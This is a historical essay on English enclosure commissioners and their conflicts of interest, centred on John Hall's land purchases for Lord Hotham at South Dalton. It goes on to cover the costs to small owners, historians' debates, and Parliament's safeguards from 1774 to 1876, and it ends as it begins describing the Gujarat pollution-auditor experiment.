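About half of the people who sold to Hotham between 1820 and 1823 had farmed their own land, and they stayed on as his tenants. Hall wrote that Thomas Stephenson would gladly sell his cottage, land and common right if he could go on farming the land as Hotham's tenant.

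Publishing the acreages would have told Sherwood what his right was worth, but he would still have wanted a farm from Hotham. He would have wanted one even if a stranger had replaced Hall, but the stranger would have had no farms to offer. Hall could settle a man's allotment as a commissioner, make him an offer as a buyer and recommend him for a tenancy as the agent, so a small owner negotiating over one of these had to think about the other two.

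Hall was also prepared to put pressure on people who resisted. Hart and Leake kept greyhounds and regularly coursed them over Hotham's land. When the two men made difficulties about the commissioners in January 1822, Hall thought of beginning "hostilities" by forbidding the coursing. John Turner, the blacksmith, refused to sell his common right or to exchange some old enclosed land with the Rector. Hall felt inclined to take Hotham's work away from him and tell all the tenants to do the same.

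This did not work on everyone. Turner still owned his property in 1832. Robert Leng, a shoemaker, also held out, and his property was not sold until 1830. Crowther thinks the delay probably brought a good price, although Leng would have had to pay his share of the enclosure's costs, which those who sold early avoided.

### How much the office added

At the start of the decade around the enclosure, 27 people paid land tax in South Dalton, but only five did within a year or two of the Act. In January 1823 Hall congratulated Hotham on being "Cock of the Field". When the award finally came in 1827, Hotham received about 1,500 acres, 94 per cent of the land allotted.

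Hall's seat on the commission does not account for all of this. Hotham bought nearly 1,000 acres in South Dalton between 1815 and 1823, and some of those purchases, including Sherwood's nine oxgangs, came years before the Act. Farm prices had fallen after the Napoleonic wars, and Crowther suggests that many owners may have been happy to let someone else carry the financial risk. Crowther also finds that owners generally needed little persuasion from Hall to sell. Hotham was also a reasonable landlord, and agreed to cut rents when Hall advised it in 1829 and 1830.

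A rich landowner could take over a township without relying on a commissioner's figures. Sir Christopher Sykes bought up Thixendale, on the Yorkshire Wolds, between 1786 and 1793. His agent was one of the commissioners for the enclosure that followed, but by then only one other owner was left to receive land.

Hotham might therefore have ended up with most of South Dalton anyway. Hall's position made more difference to the price than to who got the land. Crowther concludes that in a number of cases Hall paid less than the property was worth, and Hall's letters show that he knew it. Nobody can now say how much the sellers lost in total, because nobody knows what each would have accepted had they known the acreages.

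The letters also leave it unclear who was in charge. They give the impression that Hall suggested most of the purchases, but in his memorandum Hotham presents the whole scheme as his own. Hotham's side of the correspondence is not available.

### John Levitt at South Cave and Walkington

John Levitt was the Barnard family's steward at South Cave and served as a commissioner only twice, both times in places where the Barnards had a large estate. The first was South Cave, enclosed between 1785 and 1787. Barnard bought several large properties there between 1784 and 1787. Crowther thinks Levitt had ample opportunity to guide him to the best bargains, but she quotes no letter in which Levitt gloats over a seller's ignorance, as Hall did.

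At Walkington, where Levitt was Barnard's nominee on the panel of five, the landowner Marmaduke Constable did accuse him of bias. Constable had heard that only a majority of the panel agreed to the compensation, though he admitted he did not know whether this was true. He complained to Barnard that Levitt and the Bishop of Durham's commissioner were "standing not in a neutral but biased Situation", and that the bias "appears to have operated".

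The commoners at Walkington had a strong grievance, though it is hard to trace to Levitt. They had wanted their land in the East Wood, close to Beverley, where the soil would be valuable once it was cleared. John Lockwood, who leased the Bishop's property, persuaded them to take land elsewhere by promising not to cut the wood down. The commissioners compensated them for their rights according to the value of woodland. Soon after the award of 1796, Lockwood cleared part of the wood and turned it into farmland.

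In 1797 the commoners asked Parliament to amend the Act and give them a share that reflected the land's new use. Barnard and Lockwood opposed them, arguing this would set an "evil Precedent", and the commoners withdrew their petition in May. A neutral commissioner who believed Lockwood's promise might have valued the rights the same way. Constable's complaint shows at least one owner distrusted a panel with a steward on it, but it is much weaker evidence of misconduct than Hall's own account of what he did.

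### Stewards with little room for favour

Crowther calls Hall's oath of impartiality "an empty sham", but she does not say the same of his colleagues. She allows that Hall may have been an exception, and his letters alone cannot show that all commissioners behaved as he did.

A steward who also served as commissioner did not always have much opportunity to favour his employer. John Outram was steward to Sir Griffith Boynton when he divided Boynton's land at Barmston in the 1750s. Apart from the tithe owner, Boynton was the only person to receive land, so there were no small proprietors for Outram to disadvantage. John Raines, the steward at Burton Constable, served on several enclosures where his employer, William Constable, was lord of the manor. In each one, Constable received only two or three acres as lord. Most of his own land lay near his house and had been enclosed long before.

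## Whether commissioners as a group favoured large owners

Historians have disagreed for more than a century about whether the landowners' nominees generally favoured large owners. Few commissioners left anything as frank as John Hall's letters, so historians have had to rely on awards, minute books, petitions and tax lists.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three ways a villager could lose by enclosure. A biased commissioner might give him poor land, or too little of it. He might get nothing under the law because he could not prove a right to the common he used. Or he might receive a fair plot but be unable to pay for it. A better way of choosing commissioners could have reduced bias, but it would not by itself have changed the law or the cost.

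### The charge and the defence

Karl Marx called the enclosure Acts a form of robbery, by which landowners granted themselves the people's land. J. L. and Barbara Hammond made a similar case in *The Village Labourer* (1911), which Crowther describes as written with "Marxian fervour" but based on original research. Much of their attack was on Parliament. They pointed out that it weighed consent by the amount of property owned, not the number of people who agreed. They also noted the Commons formula "all are to have voices", which opened the committee on a bill to every MP who wished to attend, and took it as a sign that the bill faced opposition.

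Crowther found the formula in only eight eastern Yorkshire bills, several of which passed with no recorded dissent. At Cottingham, enclosed between 1766 and 1771, a friend of Sir George Metham asked for the open committee. Metham, a former MP for Hull and lord of three of the four manors, was demanding sixty acres of the best land. The solicitor for the enclosure thought it unwise to let a committee of MPs settle his demand, because they would probably give Metham more than he asked for. Metham eventually accepted sixty acres of medium quality, which the commissioners would choose. The Hammonds seem to have misread the formula, but the solicitor's opinion of Parliament was much like theirs.

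Later historians judged the commissioners more favourably. W. E. Tate, who published on enclosure from 1940 onwards, credited them with "almost an excessive regard for legality". Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer's *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2024) describes a scholarly consensus that there was little corruption, and cites Tate, E. C. K. Gonner and G. E. Mingay on how lawful the process was. Tate also thought that some MPs had gone out of their way to take part in proceedings for parishes where they or their friends had estates, but he rejected the idea that MPs did so systematically.

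Tate's evidence counts against crude misconduct, such as ignoring claims or skipping required steps, but much less against the kind of favouritism Hall practised. Anyone who read only the formal papers for South Dalton would find an oath of impartiality, two commissioners, an agreed umpire and a bill that nobody opposed.

The historian E. P. Thompson accepted that landowners had kept to the law, but he called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery, played according to fair rules", and added that property owners had made the rules. In 1966, J. D. Chambers and Mingay saw parliamentary enclosure as a major advance in recognising the rights of "the small man". Crowther replies that this may be true for people who had definite rights, but many had none. Chambers and Mingay could therefore be right about smallholders with recognised claims, and Thompson about people who had always cut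 fuel on the common without a recognised claim to it.

Historians differ similarly over the large early panels in the midlands. M. W. Beresford, writing in 1946 about Warwickshire and two neighbouring counties, compared them to a grand jury that saw to the "fair treatment of fellow landowners". J. M. Martin, writing about Warwickshire in 1965, thought the early commission was really a meeting of local gentry who reorganised the land to benefit one of themselves. Both men were describing how landowners dealt with other landowners, and a panel could have been fair between two squires while giving little thought to a cottager.

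Crowther thinks the commissioners in eastern Yorkshire generally did their work fairly and listened to small proprietors when this did not conflict with the wishes of large ones. She also thinks the commissioners' ties to the chief beneficiaries must have caused some injustice, but she presents this as an assumption, because most enclosures there are too poorly documented to test it.

### Uses without a provable right

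Many villagers used the common only because nobody stopped them. At Owthorne, enclosed between 1806 and 1815, people told the commissioners that some cottagers put out geese, donkeys or a few sheep without being strictly entitled to. They had no claim to land under an enclosure Act. According to Crowther, some commissioners gave small plots to people who could not establish a strictly legal claim. This was a kindness, and a commissioner who refused was following the law.

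Tenants of cottages with common rights were little better off. They could graze animals on the common while they lived there, but the cottage's owner held the right and received the land that replaced it. William Blamire told a parliamentary committee in 1844 that an owner would often keep this land and perhaps build another cottage on it. The tenant then paid the same rent for a cottage without the grazing. In eastern Yorkshire the lord of the manor and other large proprietors owned a great many of these cottages. An honest commissioner who applied the rules exactly would still have moved the benefit from tenant to landlord.

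National supervision of enclosure did not necessarily prevent this. The poor around Ewelme, near Wallingford, cut their fuel on the Furze Common until it was enclosed under an Act of 1852. A national body of Enclosure Commissioners then had a duty to protect the people least able to protect themselves. One man received the common and allowed no trespass on it. The cottages' owners received land for the rights their occupants had used, and this land became part of ordinary farms. The poor lost their fuel without compensation.

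Large owners still had some responsibility for such losses under the private Acts, because they promoted the bills that set the commissioners' task. A landowner who could settle in advance whose claims counted had less need of a biased commissioner. The equivalent in an audit would be the developer's control over its scope.

How much commoners stood to lose from enclosure depended on the land. In Northamptonshire's forests, common rights provided pasture for pigs, browse for cattle, and fuel, nuts and berries. Crowther reports that J. M. Neeson found opposition to almost every enclosure Act in that county. Eastern Yorkshire had little woodland or rough common left by then, and its strongest disputes were over two exceptions, the woods at Walkington and the great pasture at Wallingfen. This pattern suggests that people often opposed enclosure to keep a useful common, regardless of who would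 divide it.

### The bill for a small plot

Small owners who did receive land had to pay for it quickly. Crowther found that the shared cost of enclosure in eastern Yorkshire averaged about 14s. 6d. an acre in 1760–89 and almost 44s. in 1816–50, though she had figures for only five townships in the earlier period and three in the later one. Fencing cost another 22s. to 120s. an acre.

The shared costs often fell more heavily on small plots. In nine Warwickshire awards, Martin found that owners of less than forty acres paid over five shillings an acre more than owners of over 180 acres. At Bridlington, Richard Brown and George Darley each paid 6s. 4d. Brown's plot was a fifth of an acre and Darley's was smaller, so they paid about 32s. and 46s. an acre. Elizabeth Taylor, who received nearly eighteen acres, paid 16s. an acre. As at Preston, the likely cause is the higher value of land near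 a village, so these differences are not evidence of bias.

Fencing also cost small owners more per acre, because a small plot has more boundary relative to its area. A square plot of one acre has a boundary of about 278 yards. A square plot of a hundred acres has a boundary only ten times as long, or about 28 yards per acre. Neighbours usually divided the fencing between them, but this did not remove the difference.

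Estimates of the total cost of enclosure vary widely. Martin thought that enclosing a five-acre estate would cost £15 (£3 an acre), almost a labourer's wages for a year. Heldring and colleagues use a figure of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with twenty acres would owe £240, nearly five times what such a farm earned in a year. The £12 figure looks high for eastern Yorkshire, where even the average shared cost in 1816–50 plus the most expensive recorded fencing comes to only about £8 an acre. But even Martin's lower figure would have been hard for a cottager to raise within a few months.

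A large owner could borrow from a bank and recover the money by raising rents. Arthur Young wrote that even where enclosure was profitable, an owner often waited six or seven years to recover his costs. Some owners spent so much on enclosure that they had no money left to cultivate the new land properly.

Turner concluded that the expense of enclosure was "quite prohibitive" for many people in Buckinghamshire and was probably closely connected with changes in landownership there. He found that owners had used mortgages less than historians believed. But in 34 eastern Yorkshire townships, Crowther found that mortgages were more common than most historians had recognised and that most owners kept their land. Easier credit in Yorkshire may explain part of the difference. South Dalton looks unusual compared with those townships, because most of its owners sold to Lord Hotham.

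Honest commissioners could have done little to reduce these costs. Their own pay was about a fifth of the shared expenses, both in Crowther's accounts and in the averages in the Board of Agriculture's report of 1808. If they had done the work in half the days, a small owner would have saved perhaps a tenth of his share of those expenses, but his fence would have cost the same.

### Opposition, and people who kept quiet

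If villagers thought enclosure would cheat them, some would probably have opposed the bills. Crowther counted opposition to 48 of 80 eastern Yorkshire bills before 1780 (60 per cent) and to 20 of 59 afterwards (34 per cent). In 37 of the 66 cases where owners refused consent or stayed neutral, they together held less than a tenth of the property. They held more than a fifth in only three cases, and the information on nine was incomplete.

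The fall after 1780 could have happened without commissioners becoming fairer. Corn prices were high during the Napoleonic wars, and owners on the lower Wolds could plough up large sheep-walks after enclosure. On the western edge of the Wolds, several of the later enclosures involved hardly anyone who could have objected. At Londesborough all the land went to one man, and at Great Givendale it went to three.

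Opposition was more common in the lowlands (31 of 56 bills) than in the uplands (37 of 83). The lowlands had more small owners, who had less chance of earning back the cost with new crops because the soil was heavy. Crowther suggests that limited finances could explain their resistance. If so, this pattern is evidence about the expense of enclosure more than about who carried it out.

Elsewhere, about half the bills in Nottinghamshire had everyone's recorded consent, compared with 54 of 154 in Leicestershire and very few in Buckinghamshire.

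An unopposed bill is not good evidence that a village was content. Landless labourers and cottage tenants were not counted when consents were tallied, and even the objections of people who were counted could go unrecorded. The committee on Walkington's 1794 bill recorded no dissent, although the owners had quarrelled over enclosure for thirty years and the commoners asked Parliament to amend the Act in 1797.

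At Brandesburton in the 1840s, Emmanuel Hospital, a rich London institution that had a large interest in the common and was promoting its enclosure, promised the other owners that the expenses would be no more than £750 if nobody opposed the bill. A small owner who objected would have risked higher expenses for his neighbours as well as himself.

The recorded refusals are not much easier to interpret. Robert Benington, a Quaker, would not sign anything to do with tithes. John Greame refused at Bessingby because he did not want to have himself to blame if he disliked his allotment. An owner of 37 oxgangs at Rudston had resolved not to sign and would not break his word, since he knew the owners of enough property had consented without him. Several others refused to sign but said they had no objection to the bill.

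After the award, owners could appeal to the Quarter Sessions, the local court of magistrates. Crowther searched the court's files and found that no proprietor in eastern Yorkshire had done so. The magistrates came from the local gentry, so a small owner had reason to expect little sympathy. At Ulceby in Lincolnshire, even the vicar, the Reverend Bowstead, thought an appeal hopeless. He believed that the commissioner John Burcham, who was also the principal proprietor's steward, had treated him unjustly, and he complained to his bishop. The bishop replied that commissioners had such complete power that nobody could expect to win against them.

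Owners who stayed silent were not necessarily unhappy. In eastern Yorkshire, small proprietors were generally more prominent in the townships that enclosed before 1780 than in those that enclosed after 1790, whereas in Buckinghamshire their opposition delayed enclosure. Crowther also found no riots over enclosure in eastern Yorkshire. Labourers there could find more work as farmers ploughed up new land, which may have softened the loss of the common. She leaves open what labourers and small owners thought.

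### Reputation and fair dealing

In 1808 the Board of Agriculture claimed that unjust commissioners would not find further work. The argument had some force for large owners, because they did the hiring. A tithe owner or squire who felt cheated could nominate someone else next time and advise his friends to do the same. But the threat of losing work would have protected a cottager only if a large owner learned that the cottager had been wronged and cared enough to turn down a commissioner who had served the owner well.

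A commissioner's misconduct was not easy to discover. Thomas Stone wrote in 1800 that a commissioner could get away with a certain amount of corruption "without detection". The report of 1808 compared the commissioner to "a sort of despotic monarch" whose decisions in many cases could not be appealed. After his purchases at South Dalton, Hall served at Cherry Burton under an Act of 1823 and at North Ferriby under one of 1824. This does not prove that the owners who accepted him approved of his methods, since his letters were private and conduct that nobody knew about could not harm his reputation.

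Some commissioners nevertheless took care over people who could do nothing for their careers. William Elmhirst, who worked in Lincolnshire, always allotted the small plots first and put them in the most convenient places. He saw "no partiality in defending those who cannot defend or help themselves". Each plot a commissioner placed reduced the choice for the next, so an owner of two acres who came last might get an awkward corner far from his house. A number of commissioners in eastern Yorkshire did much the same as Elmhirst. Large owners probably lost little by this, as the plots were small, so it is weaker evidence of what a commissioner would do when a large owner had something to lose.

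Quakers served on at least a third of eastern Yorkshire's enclosures. Their religion excluded them from political and municipal life, and many took up surveying. Three generations of the Dickinson family worked on 75 enclosures in the East Riding between them. Thomas Clarkson, who was not a Quaker, wrote in 1807 that Quakers in business took care not to use their knowledge to exploit other people's ignorance. Hall did exploit the sellers' ignorance at South Dalton. W. S. Rodgers, who studied commissioners in the West Riding, had no doubt that the Quakers among them were impartial.

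Crowther is more cautious and thinks small proprietors were probably less likely to suffer when a Quaker was involved. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on the Quakers' general reputation and on evidence such as the diary of William Stickney, a Quaker commissioner who constantly examined his conscience. It is not based on a comparison of what small owners received from Quakers and from other commissioners, which would be hard to make because Quakers and other commissioners often sat on the same panels. Joseph Dickinson, the busiest of the Quakers after 1780, shared eleven of his enclosures with Hall.

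### Yields and inequality in 3,641 parishes

Heldring and colleagues studied the effects of enclosure statistically. Their sample of about 3,641 parishes included 1,163 that enclosed by Act between 1750 and 1830. They took wheat yields and the value of each person's land from the tithe surveys that followed an Act of 1836.

Many parishes without an enclosure Act had already enclosed part of their land privately, so they had less to gain from an Act and probably had some of the benefits already. Simply comparing them with parishes that had an Act would therefore mislead. The researchers needed something that made an Act more likely without otherwise affecting farming. They used the committees of local MPs that examined each bill, on the theory that some were stricter than others. For each parish, they calculated the share of enclosure petitions that had succeeded among the 350 nearest parishes,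 leaving out the parish itself so that its own merits could not affect the figure. A parish was 58 to 77 percentage points more likely to be enclosed if all of these petitions had succeeded than if none had.

They then used the part of enclosure that this success rate predicted to estimate the effect on each outcome. In simplified form the model is

Y = β₁E + β₂X + V

where Y is the outcome, E is 1 if the parish enclosed by Act and 0 if it did not, X stands for soil, location and similar factors, and V is everything else. The coefficient β₁ is the estimated effect of enclosure.

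For wheat, β₁ was 0.45 on the logarithm of yield, which Heldring and colleagues report as a 45 per cent increase (an exact conversion gives 57 per cent). The standard error was 0.19, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.82. The estimate applies only to parishes whose decision to seek an Act could have depended on its chances in Parliament. For parishes in general, the estimated effect was 75 to 78 per cent smaller, which is a yield increase of roughly a tenth.

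Inequality in land also rose, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds land of equal value and approaches 1 when one person holds nearly all of it. Enclosure raised the coefficient by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. The researchers counted tenants who owned nothing as holding land worth zero, so the coefficient would rise if a small owner sold his land and stayed on as a tenant, as many of Hotham's sellers did.

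The estimate cannot show how much of this came from landowners choosing the commissioners. E records only whether a parish had an Act, and an Act brought new roads, compact farms, legal rules about claims and heavy bills as well as commissioners. A strict committee in London could change a parish's chance of getting all of these together, but the researchers had no separate measure of who nominated the panel. Inequality could have risen because commissioners undervalued small holdings, because the owners of those holdings could not pay for fences, or because a neighbour made them a good offer. To isolate the effect of appointment, a researcher would need parishes with similar Acts and owners but different people choosing the commissioners, as well as a record of what each owner held before and after enclosure.

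## Parliament's rules on who could be a commissioner, 1774–1845

Parliament tried several times to control enclosure commissioners. Until 1836 it relied mainly on standing orders, which set out what promoters had to do before the House would pass a bill and which clauses the bill had to contain. Those clauses became law in the parish once the bill passed. But an Act was valid even if its bill had broken a standing order, so a breach mattered only if somebody raised it before the bill passed.

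### Notice and accounts

Before 1774, promoters could take an enclosure bill to London before most of the village had heard of it. In 1774 the House of Commons ordered them to fix a notice to the church door on three Sundays. A booklet of Commons rules on bills for enclosure, drainage, turnpike roads and navigations came out in London the same year.

The notice gave opponents time to organise a counter-petition, but no say in who the commissioners would be. At Newport Pagnell in 1794, the promoters could have obeyed the order without consulting the other landowners, by settling everything among themselves and then posting the notice on all three Sundays.

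Another order, of 27 April 1774, required every enclosure bill to contain a clause making the commissioners account for what they charged the proprietors and what they spent. This answered part of Arthur Young's complaint that commissioners decided their own pay, but the Commons replaced the order on 27 June 1799, evidently finding it too vague.

The new resolution, printed as *Resolved, that the standing order of the House* (1799), was much more specific. The commissioners had to keep an account book at their clerk's office and let any proprietor inspect it at reasonable times, with a penalty for refusing. Whenever they had raised £50, they had to pay it to a banker, or to someone else a majority of the proprietors approved. The banker could release money only on a written order that named the payee and the service. Any money left over went back to the proprietors in proportion to what they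 had paid.

The 1793 arrangement at Hollym and Withernsea, which let only owners of more than fifty acres see the accounts, would have broken this rule. A small owner could now discover that a commissioner had charged for 183 days when the work took 68. But the resolution gave proprietors only the right to inspect the bills, not to refuse them, so he would still have had to find a way to get his money back.

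### The bar on landowners' agents

The Commons had no rule about who could serve until 1801, when it barred bills from naming anybody "interested in the Inclosure" as commissioner, surveyor or valuer. The order also excluded "the Agent ordinarily entrusted" with managing an interested person's estate. This second exclusion would have kept John Levitt, the Barnards' steward, off the panels at South Cave and Walkington.

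The order still allowed a land agent to divide a parish in which his employer had no stake. Of the about 130 commissioners who served in eastern Yorkshire, ten worked as land agents at some time.

Owners could have complied without much difficulty. In eastern Yorkshire they usually hired nearby men to save money, and only eight of the 130 commissioners lived outside Yorkshire. But in Buckinghamshire, 34 of the 67 who served before 1790 came from other counties, mostly neighbouring ones. A parish that had to turn down a steward could therefore find someone else if it was willing to pay for extra travel.

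The order did not bar a surveyor or attorney who did occasional work for a large owner, even if he hoped for more, because he was not the agent "ordinarily entrusted" with the estate. It also did not mention the clerk, who kept the minutes and drew up the award. James Collins, the Duke of Devonshire's agent, was clerk at North Dalton in 1777 and could still have been clerk there after 1801.

The rule also did not cover family ties. Robert Dunn, who worked on fifteen East Riding enclosures, was the father-in-law of William Iveson, a Hedon attorney who was also a commissioner. Iveson and his brother acted as solicitors and clerks for many enclosures in Holderness, where Dunn's family lived. When Dunn died during the enclosure of Hollym and Withernsea, his son James took his place. Such connections were natural in a small trade that fathers taught to their sons, and they are not evidence of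 cheating. But a proprietor with a complaint about a commissioner could easily have had to take it to one of the commissioner's relatives.

### Etton and Ulceby

The rule depended on owners insisting on it. The owners at Etton who objected to the land agent William Ware in 1818 were right under the order, but Ware's employer, one of the largest proprietors, refused to choose anyone else. The objectors gave way, and Ware served.

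Ware's employer had a strong bargaining position because a bill needed the consent of large owners. Under the usual four-fifths standard, anyone with more than a fifth of the property could put a bill at risk by refusing to sign. It is not certain that the employer owned that much, but the other owners evidently preferred a biased commissioner to the risk of losing the enclosure. Once they had dropped the matter, nobody had much reason to raise it with the Commons.

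The order seems to have also covered John Hall at Etton, since his employer, Lord Hotham, already owned a little land there. In 1822 it certainly covered him at South Dalton, where Hotham was lord of the manor, but that bill passed unopposed.

At Ulceby, also in 1818, John Burcham was steward to Lord Yarborough, who owned almost half the land in the township. The other owners could not have reached four-fifths without Yarborough. The vicar, the Reverend Bowstead, may have been wrong in complaining about his own allotment, but he also objected to being judged by the principal proprietor's steward, and the Commons had accepted that same objection in 1801.

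These cases are known because letters and complaints survive. A steward who stood aside because of the order would have left much less evidence, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often owners obeyed it. They show that a large owner could break the rule with little consequence for himself.

### The commissioner's oath and the ban on buying land

The General Inclosure Act of July 1801 collected clauses that promoters usually put into private Acts, so that each new bill did not have to repeat them. One was the commissioner's oath, which private Acts had already required. John Chamberlin and John Davis, the commissioners for Sherington in Buckinghamshire, took one at their first meeting at the Swan in Newport Pagnell, according to the award transcribed in MK Heritage's *1796 Enclosure Map*.

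Under the 1801 Act, a commissioner swore to carry out his duties "faithfully, impartially and honestly" and without favour or prejudice towards anyone. The local Act of 1812 that the Badsey Society reproduces required almost the same oath from an umpire. The oath required a commissioner to be fair, but not to disclose who employed him, what his relatives owned or whether he was helping anybody buy land in the parish. It may have influenced a conscientious man, but Hall bought land for Hotham while bound by it. The sellers never saw his calculations, so they could not have checked them against his promise.

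A firmer rule in section 2 of the Act barred a commissioner from buying land in the parish until five years after the award. This removed the temptation to undervalue a plot and then buy it cheaply. A breach would have been fairly easy to spot, since land changed hands by written deeds.

The ban covered purchases in the commissioner's own name and in "the names of … others", so he could not buy through a friend. It probably did not cover a purchase for an employer. When Hall negotiated for a cottage that Hotham paid for and kept, Hotham was the buyer. The Act could therefore stop a commissioner from buying a few acres for himself but leave him free to help his patron acquire hundreds.

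Judges in the Court of Chancery were stricter with people in positions of trust. They held that someone who could not buy an estate for himself could not buy it as someone else's agent either. An arbitrator could not buy the unsettled claims of the parties before him, which is close to what a commissioner did when he bought common rights before announcing their acreage. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, described a solicitor who learned that he could sell a bankrupt's estate for £1,400, kept this to himself and agreed to buy it for £350.

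Eldon favoured banning all purchases by trustees, even honest ones, because in most cases "no court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". If a trustee broke the rule, the beneficiary could ask for the land back by returning the price, without having to prove that the trustee had profited.

A seller at South Dalton might have used this argument against Hotham, though Chancery might not have treated an enclosure commissioner like a trustee. The seller would first have had to find out what Hall knew. John Sherwood would then have had to sue Hotham, from whom he hoped to rent a farm.

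### Appeals to Quarter Sessions

Every enclosure Act included a right of appeal to Quarter Sessions, and in 1799 the Commons tried to make it easier to use. Commissioners now had to read out and sign the award at a meeting of the proprietors, after at least ten days' notice in a county newspaper, so small owners no longer had to find out by chance that the commissioners had finished. The award was proclaimed in the parish church the following Sunday, and from then on it counted as complete for the purpose of an appeal.

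By then it was usually too late to change much. Owners had often worked their new plots for several years and paid for the fences. If an appeal had given one man a better field, his neighbours might have had to move their boundaries too. A magistrate who thought an allotment slightly unfair would have had good practical reasons to leave it alone.

Fear is a more likely explanation than consistent fairness for at least part of the absence of appeals in eastern Yorkshire. Even the fairest commissioners presumably made some mistakes in about 150 enclosures. In the case of the Ulceby complaint, Bowstead did not appeal because he feared "the overwhelming influence of the powerful parties".

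A right of appeal that nobody uses can still deter misconduct if officials fear it. Commissioners had little reason to fear it if even a vicar and his bishop thought resistance hopeless. The right of appeal probably added very little to p, the chance of exposure in the earlier inequality.

### Counting owners as well as acres, 1836

The UK Parliament's *Inclosure Act 1836* allowed owners to enclose open fields, meadows and pastures without a private Act. They first had to hold a public meeting, with fourteen days' notice on the church door and in a newspaper. Two-thirds of the people with an interest in the land, together holding two-thirds of its value, then had to consent in writing.

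In the invented parish, the three large owners could have met Parliament's usual standard by themselves. Once people were also counted, those three would have needed at least 26 of the forty smallholders to sign with them. Choosing commissioners also required a majority, by both number and value, of those who came to a meeting.

The 1836 Act was less strict about landowners' agents. It required a commissioner to be "not interested in the Premises", and a steward who owned no land in the parish could argue that he qualified. The standing order of 1801 would have excluded him, but it applied to bills, and an enclosure under the Act did not need a bill.

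### National commissioners and local valuers, 1845

Parliament's most thorough safeguards came late, since it had already passed more than seven in ten of its enclosure Acts by 1819. The *Inclosure Act 1845* split the old commissioner's job between a national body and a local valuer. The national body, the Inclosure Commissioners for England and Wales, decided whether an enclosure should go ahead and on what terms, while the valuer heard the claims and divided the land.

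| | National commissioners | Local valuer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | A Secretary of State chose two; the head of the Crown's Woods and Forests department was chairman | A meeting of proprietors, or the national commissioners if the meeting was split |
| Who paid them | The Treasury | The proprietors |
| Who could not serve | No rule against landowners' agents in the appointment section | Anyone with an interest in the enclosure, or the usual agent of such a person |

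The national commissioners no longer depended on landowners for their next appointment. Two of them answered to the Secretary of State, who had appointed them and could dismiss them at any time. Only one national commissioner could draw a salary, of up to £1,500 a year. The commissioners sent out assistant commissioners, who earned at most three guineas a day from public funds and could not work on an enclosure in which they or their employers had an interest.

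Owners of at least a third of the property by value could apply for an enclosure. An assistant commissioner then inspected the land and held a public meeting to hear objections. The national commissioners had to consider the "Health, Comfort, and Convenience" of people living nearby as well as the advantage to the owners. If they approved, they published the terms in a provisional order and asked the owners to consent. Enclosing most common land on manorial waste, or land close to London and other large towns, also required Parliament's approval in each case.

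The 1845 Act had a weaker consent rule than the one in 1836. It generally required consent from the holders of two-thirds of the interests in the land, measured by value. The number of people consenting mattered only where the freemen or householders of a town held rights. A lord of the manor could usually block the enclosure of his own waste. A cottager who rented from year to year did not count as a person interested in the land, and his landlord voted in his place.

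Small owners had more influence over the choice of valuer. Under section 33, a valuer needed a majority of those at the meeting, both by number and by value. In the invented parish, the three large owners could obtain consent for the enclosure by themselves, but if all forty smallholders turned up and voted against their candidate for valuer, the choice passed to the national commissioners. The smallholders could not appoint their own candidate either.

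Section 33 also wrote the 1801 disqualification into statute, so it no longer depended on MPs enforcing their own standing order. An owner in the position of Ware's employer could not simply refuse to pick someone else, because the national commissioners would choose if the meeting failed to agree. He could still threaten to withhold his consent before the meeting.

The proprietors kept considerable control over the valuer's work. They negotiated his pay and gave him instructions on matters such as roads and drains, although the national commissioners could overrule them on both. If the commissioners altered the instructions, the enclosure could not proceed until a majority by number and by value approved the changes at another meeting. Large owners who disliked a change could therefore hold up the enclosure, as could smallholders if enough of them attended.

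Disputed claims got a better hearing. The valuer could ask for a barrister of at least five years' standing to help him, and then had to follow the barrister's decisions on those claims. Under sections 55 to 57 of the 1845 Act, he had to deposit a list of the claims he had allowed. The national commissioners could rehear a claim, and a further appeal was possible after that. A small owner could therefore challenge a decision before the award was final, and his neighbours had not appointed the people who reheard his case.

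Appeals could still be expensive, because anyone who wanted a jury to settle a parish or manor boundary had to provide a bond with two guarantors and pay the costs if the jury found against him.

Parliament also lengthened the ban on buying land. Under the 1801 Act the ban ended five years after the award, but section 129 of the 1845 Act barred a valuer from buying land in the parish until seven years after the award was confirmed. Neither Act's ban mentioned purchases made for an employer, but this mattered less under the 1845 Act because a landowner's regular agent could no longer be the valuer.

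### Land for the poor and for recreation

The 1845 Act let the national commissioners require that some land be reserved for the public as a condition of enclosing a waste or year-round common. For recreation, they could require up to ten acres in parishes with at least 10,000 people and up to four in parishes with fewer than 2,000. If a parish that small enclosed 2,000 acres of waste, four acres would be 0.2 per cent of it.

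Land for the labouring poor had no fixed limit, but it carried a rent, payable to people who received land in the enclosure. The commissioners did not have to reserve land for either purpose, but if they chose not to, they had to give their reasons in an annual report to Parliament, where MPs could object. The Act exempted village greens from enclosure.

Another section let villagers who had used a common without a provable right make claims that would otherwise have failed in law, provided they could prove sixty years' use. In principle this helped people such as the Owthorne cottagers who kept geese and donkeys on the common, though a poor family might have struggled to find witnesses who remembered that far back.

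The national commissioners' independence from the landlords did not save the fuel supply of the poor around Ewelme, because the Act they administered still treated a right attached to a cottage as the property of the cottage's owner.

By the late 1860s critics in Parliament, including the MP Henry Fawcett, were attacking the commissioners for reserving too little land for the public. MPs also worried about promoters who avoided the national commissioners by bringing a private bill, as they had before 1845. Hansard records that in August 1872 the Commons adopted a standing order on private bills for enclosures that the commissioners could have handled. The order required the committee on any such bill to make a special report to the House.

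The Commons Act 1876 went further and required promoters to satisfy the commissioners and Parliament that an enclosure would benefit the neighbourhood as well as private interests. The Act also offered schemes to regulate and improve a common while keeping it open, roughly what Parliament had tried to encourage in 1773.

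## Pollution auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

Parliament never chose commissioners one way in half the parishes and another way in the rest, so nobody can say how much its rules changed their decisions. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did make this kind of comparison, for pollution auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they and the state's regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories. They then sent a second team to measure the same pollution and compared its readings with the auditors'.

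### Auditors hired by the factories

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections were failing to enforce the legal limits. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. A team from the firm spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

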